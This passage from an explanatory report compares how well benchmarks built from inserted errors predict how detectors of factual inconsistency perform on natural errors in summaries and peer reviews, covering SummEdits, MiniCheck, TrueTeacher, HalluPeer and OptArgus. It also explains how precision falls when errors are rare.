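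| Detector | SummEdits | AggreFact, Laban and colleagues | AggreFact, untuned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.4 | 73.6 | 71.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 71.3 | 70.2 | 67.8 |
| PaLM 2 | 69.0 | 57.0 | 55.7 |
| QAFactEval | 65.7 | 73.9 | 58.2 |
| SummaC | 58.8 | 71.6 | 56.3 |
| DAE | 55.7 | 76.0 | 55.0 |

The language models have no thresholds, and their scores differ by at most 2.4 points between the two sets of AggreFact results. The specialised detectors score 15 to 21 points lower without tuning. For these six detectors, the correlation between SummEdits and AggreFact scores is −0.49 using the AggreFact results from Laban and colleagues and 0.83 using the untuned results.

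A correlation of 0.83 or more among six detectors would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The two studies also used different prompts and may have used different versions of the detectors. But thresholds are the most likely reason that only the specialised detectors changed so much.

Tuning a threshold requires labelled examples like the summaries the detector will check, and anyone who has enough of these can choose a detector by comparing detectors on them directly, without SummEdits. SummEdits was a fairly good guide when thresholds were untuned, as they must be for anyone who has no such examples.

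Rankings of newer models also vary between sets of natural errors, so no single benchmark, natural or artificial, could match them all. The results site Wizwand lists scores from January 2026 on two sets that appear to be the halves of TofuEval. In *Binary Fact-checking on MeetingBank*, GPT-5 is first and GPT-4.1 second. In *Binary Fact-checking on MediaSum*, which covers interviews, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is first, GPT-5 fourth and GPT-4.1 seventh.

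### MiniCheck: learning from artificial errors

If artificial errors had little in common with real ones, training on them shouldn't help a detector find real ones. Detectors trained on rule-made errors often did badly on real summaries, but MiniCheck did much better. Its developers made unsupported claims mostly by removing evidence from the document, without editing the claim. Suppose the claim is "The motion to close the library passed by five votes":

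1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into separate facts. This one contains a single fact.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination, such as "Seven councillors voted to close the library" and "Two councillors voted against closing it".
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes the content of both sentences. This document and the claim form a supported example.
4. GPT-4 writes another document from the same material but without one of the sentences. If the vote against is missing, nobody can work out the margin. GPT-4 checks that what remains doesn't support the fact, and the claim and new document then form an unsupported example.

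A second method starts with human-written documents. GPT-4 summarises a passage in one sentence, and a program then deletes the passage's sentences one at a time to find which facts in the summary each deletion leaves unsupported.

Goyal and Durrett had tried a simpler version of this idea by cutting words from source sentences. The idea allows the same claim to appear with both labels, so a detector can't learn the label from the claim's wording alone. It also requires the detector to combine information from several sentences, which swapping a name or number rarely does.

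The two methods produced 14,000 examples. The developers added 21,000 from ANLI, a collection of text pairs labelled by whether one text follows from the other, and trained a model with 770 million parameters. They tested it on *LLM-AggreFact*, which combines ten human-labelled datasets. Most of the claims come from language models and some from people, but none contains a deliberately inserted error. Four of the datasets contain summaries. The table shows balanced accuracy in per cent.

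| Detector | All ten datasets | Four summary datasets | Cost of about 13,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3 | 73.6 | $107 |
| MiniCheck | 74.7 | 73.8 | $0.24 |
| AlignScore | 70.4 | 66.4 | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck's base model, trained only on ANLI | 61.4 | 57.2 | $0.24 |

MiniCheck matched GPT-4 at less than 1/400 of the cost. The last row suggests that the artificial examples made a large difference, although the model in that row also trained on more of ANLI than MiniCheck did. AlignScore, an existing detector trained on 4.7 million examples, provides a cleaner comparison. Training it further on only the 14,000 artificial examples raised its average from 70.4% to 72.7%.

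This is good evidence that training on artificial errors can help detectors find natural ones. It's weaker evidence about how to test detectors, because over-representing difficult inferences can be harmless in a training set but could make a test rank detectors in the wrong order.

A larger version, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, later became the best model on the benchmark, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, in an update that also added Claude 3.5 Sonnet. General models have since moved ahead. In the January 2026 listings, MiniCheck scores 77.8 on meetings against GPT-5's 87.6, and 74.3 on interviews against 85.4 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. (These are macro-F1 scores, so they aren't comparable with the table.)

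Small detectors can still compete, at least outside summarisation. Wizwand's *Multi-hop Faithfulness Hallucination Detection on HoVer Refined* lists results from December 2025 on claims that require several pieces of evidence. FaithLens, a detector based on an 8B Llama model, scores 82.9, compared with 82.6 for GPT-4.1 and 74.9 for the 7B MiniCheck.

### TrueTeacher: natural errors with artificial labels

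*TrueTeacher* (Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues, 2023) used natural errors instead of inserted ones. Five versions of T5, from small to very large, summarised CNN and Daily Mail articles. Google's FLAN-PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, then judged whether each summary was consistent with its article. This produced 1.4 million training examples without any human labelling. Experts checked 100 of them and found that 89 were labelled correctly.

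To compare this approach with inserted errors, Gekhman and colleagues took 100,000 examples from each method, all based on CNN and Daily Mail articles. They added each set to ANLI, trained the 11-billion-parameter T5 on each combination, and tested it on real model summaries with human labels. The table gives ROC AUC in per cent.

| Added training data | CNN/Daily Mail summaries | XSum summaries |
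|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 85.0 |
| FactCC's rules | 84.2 | 81.3 |
| Balachandran and colleagues' replacements | 83.0 | 74.0 |
| Falsesum | 87.8 | 75.4 |
| TrueTeacher | 87.9 | 86.0 |

On CNN and Daily Mail summaries, Falsesum's inserted errors were as useful for training a detector as natural ones. On XSum, they made the detector almost ten points worse than it was with no added data. Only TrueTeacher improved the results on both. But the XSum comparison favours TrueTeacher because its summarisers were trained on XSum's summaries, so its training examples resembled the XSum test in style, even though they were about other articles.

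Gekhman and colleagues also tested whether Falsesum's problem was its unnatural text or its wrong labels. Averaged over the test sets, a detector trained on Falsesum and ANLI scored 80.8%, and one trained on TrueTeacher and ANLI scored 86.4%. Relabelling the Falsesum examples with FLAN-PaLM raised the first score to 85.3%. Flipping enough of TrueTeacher's labels to match Falsesum's labelling error rate lowered the second to 85.5%.

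Better labels alone therefore recovered 4.5 of the 5.6 points. With a much smaller T5 model, they recovered 5.4 of 8.4. This suggests that some of the poor reputation of inserted errors comes from unchecked edits, which is encouraging for SummEdits, where people check the label of every edit.

TrueTeacher's detector, trained on the full dataset, scored 87.8% on the summary part of the *TRUE* benchmark, compared with 84.9% for FLAN-PaLM, the model that labelled the detector's training data. But the summaries in *TRUE* come from older models, and *LLM-AggreFact*'s published comparison doesn't include TrueTeacher, so it is hard to say which of the two approaches now works better.

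### Recent tests outside summarisation

*HalluPeer*, the 2026 study of peer reviews, allows a comparison of the same detectors on inserted and real errors. The table shows two detectors trained on inserted errors and two models that only received a prompt. Half of the reviews in the inserted-error test contained an error, compared with 20 of the 1,161 real reviews.

| Detector | Accuracy on inserted errors | Real errors found | False alarms in 1,141 reviews | Balanced accuracy on real errors |
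|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 88% | 16 of 20 | 264 | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 86% | 20 of 20 | 252 | 89.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 63% | 19 of 20 | 337 | 82.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 56% | 20 of 20 | 376 | 83.5% |

The trained 7B model came first on inserted errors, 32 points ahead of GPT-OSS-120B, but last on real errors, five points behind that model. The test had only 20 real errors, so the order of the last three places is uncertain, but the 7B model's large lead on inserted errors clearly did not carry over to real ones. A benchmark of inserted errors is therefore a poor way to compare a detector trained on similar insertions with one that wasn't.

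Qwen3-32B inserted the errors in the trained detectors' training data, but the detectors had learned more than that model's style of editing. When Mistral or Llama inserted the test errors instead, the trained 32B detector's F1 score on whole reviews changed by at most two points. However, all three models followed the same instructions and list of error types, so this doesn't show how the detector would handle other kinds of error.

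A detector that finds all 20 errors may still miss others. One that catches 90% of real errors has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of finding all 20. When a detector finds 20 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the share of real errors it catches runs from 83% to 100%.

Training Qwen3-32B on inserted errors increased the number of errors it found only from 19 to 20. The drop in its false alarms, from 337 to 252, is better evidence that the training helped. Claude Opus 4.7, without such training, found 17 of the errors with only three false alarms, which is a better result for most purposes.

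In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) report tests on correct cases, cases with inserted errors and cases with natural errors. They studied language models that turn a planning problem, such as a delivery schedule, into equations and code. They compared a single prompted model with OptArgus, a system in which several specialised agents each check one part of the work.

| Test | Measure | Single model | OptArgus |
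|---|---|---|---|
| 484 correct cases | share with no false alarm | 48.3% | 85.3% |
| 1,266 inserted errors | first diagnosis names the right broad category | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| 6,292 model outputs | F1 for detecting an error | 52.1% | 61.7% |

OptArgus did better than the other detector on all three tests, and again in a repeat with a different underlying model. But with only two detectors, a test that ranked them at random would pick the same winner half the time. The tests also use different measures, so the table can't show whether inserted errors were easier to find than natural ones. The detectors differed most on the correct cases. False alarms lower F1, so OptArgus may have scored higher on natural outputs mainly because it raised fewer false alarms, rather than because it found more errors.

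### The accuracy to expect in use

Even if a benchmark ranks detectors correctly, its scores may be too high or too low. GPT-4 scored 8.8 points higher on SummEdits than on AggreFact, and PaLM 2 scored 12 points higher. But on BUMP, most detectors scored lower than on an earlier set of natural errors. A user therefore cannot predict accuracy on real summaries by subtracting a fixed amount from a benchmark score.

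Another problem remains even when a detector performs equally well on inserted and natural errors. Suppose that it catches 80% of inconsistent summaries and wrongly flags 20% of consistent ones. Its balanced accuracy is 80% however common errors are. But someone who uses it will also want to know its *precision*, the share of flagged summaries that are really inconsistent. If π is the share of all summaries that are inconsistent, *r* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate:

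precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

In SummEdits, 63% of the summaries are inconsistent. The table compares 1,000 summaries at that rate with 1,000 from a summariser that makes errors in 5% of its summaries.

| | 63% inconsistent | 5% inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent summaries | 630 | 50 |
| Caught by the detector | 504 | 40 |
| Consistent summaries wrongly flagged | 74 | 190 |
| Precision | 87% | 17% |

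On the benchmark, seven out of eight warnings are right. In use, five out of six are wrong, although the detector hasn't changed.

An error rate of 5% is realistic for some summarisers. In RAGTruth, the rate was 5.7% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 7.8% for GPT-4, and at 7.8% the detector's precision would be 25%. Those models date from 2023, and the rates for newer models are often measured by detectors instead of people. For example, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes how the company Vectara has tracked the error rates of language models since 2023 with its own detector, HHEM.

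Rates measured this way can be badly wrong. The detector in the example flags 230 of the 1,000 summaries when only 50 are inconsistent, so the measured error rate is 23%. Subtracting *f* from the flagged share and dividing by *r* − *f* gives the true rate: (0.23 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 5%. But this works only if *r* and *f* are the detector's rates on that summariser's own output, and measuring them requires human labels.

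Even a detector that raises far fewer false alarms can have low precision. If 5% of summaries were inconsistent, a detector that caught 76% of them and wrongly flagged 9% of the consistent ones would have a precision of only about 31%.

*HalluPeer* contains a real example of such a drop. The trained Qwen3-32B detector had a precision of 87% on reviews with inserted errors, but only 20 of its 272 warnings (7.4%) about real reviews were correct. Most of the drop occurred because real errors were rarer. Even with the same detection and false-alarm rates as on the benchmark, the detector would have had a precision of only about 10% on the real reviews. Its false-alarm rate also rose from about 13% to 22%, possibly because the benchmark used only reviews whose main points matched the paper's final assessment, while the real test also included other reviews.

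When errors are rare, reducing false alarms raises precision far more than catching more errors does. In the 5% example, a detector that caught every error but had a 20% false-alarm rate would have only 21% precision. To reach 80% precision while catching 80% of errors, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 1%. A benchmark measures the false-alarm rate only on its consistent summaries, so these need to resemble ordinary correct summaries as much as the inserted errors need to resemble natural ones.

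A detector with low precision can still save work. In the 5% example, a person who reads only the 230 flagged summaries will find 40 of the 50 inconsistent ones. Of the 770 unflagged summaries, 10 (1.3%) are inconsistent, compared with 5% of the full set. That is useful if someone can read the flagged summaries, but deleting them automatically would discard 190 consistent summaries to remove 40 inconsistent ones.
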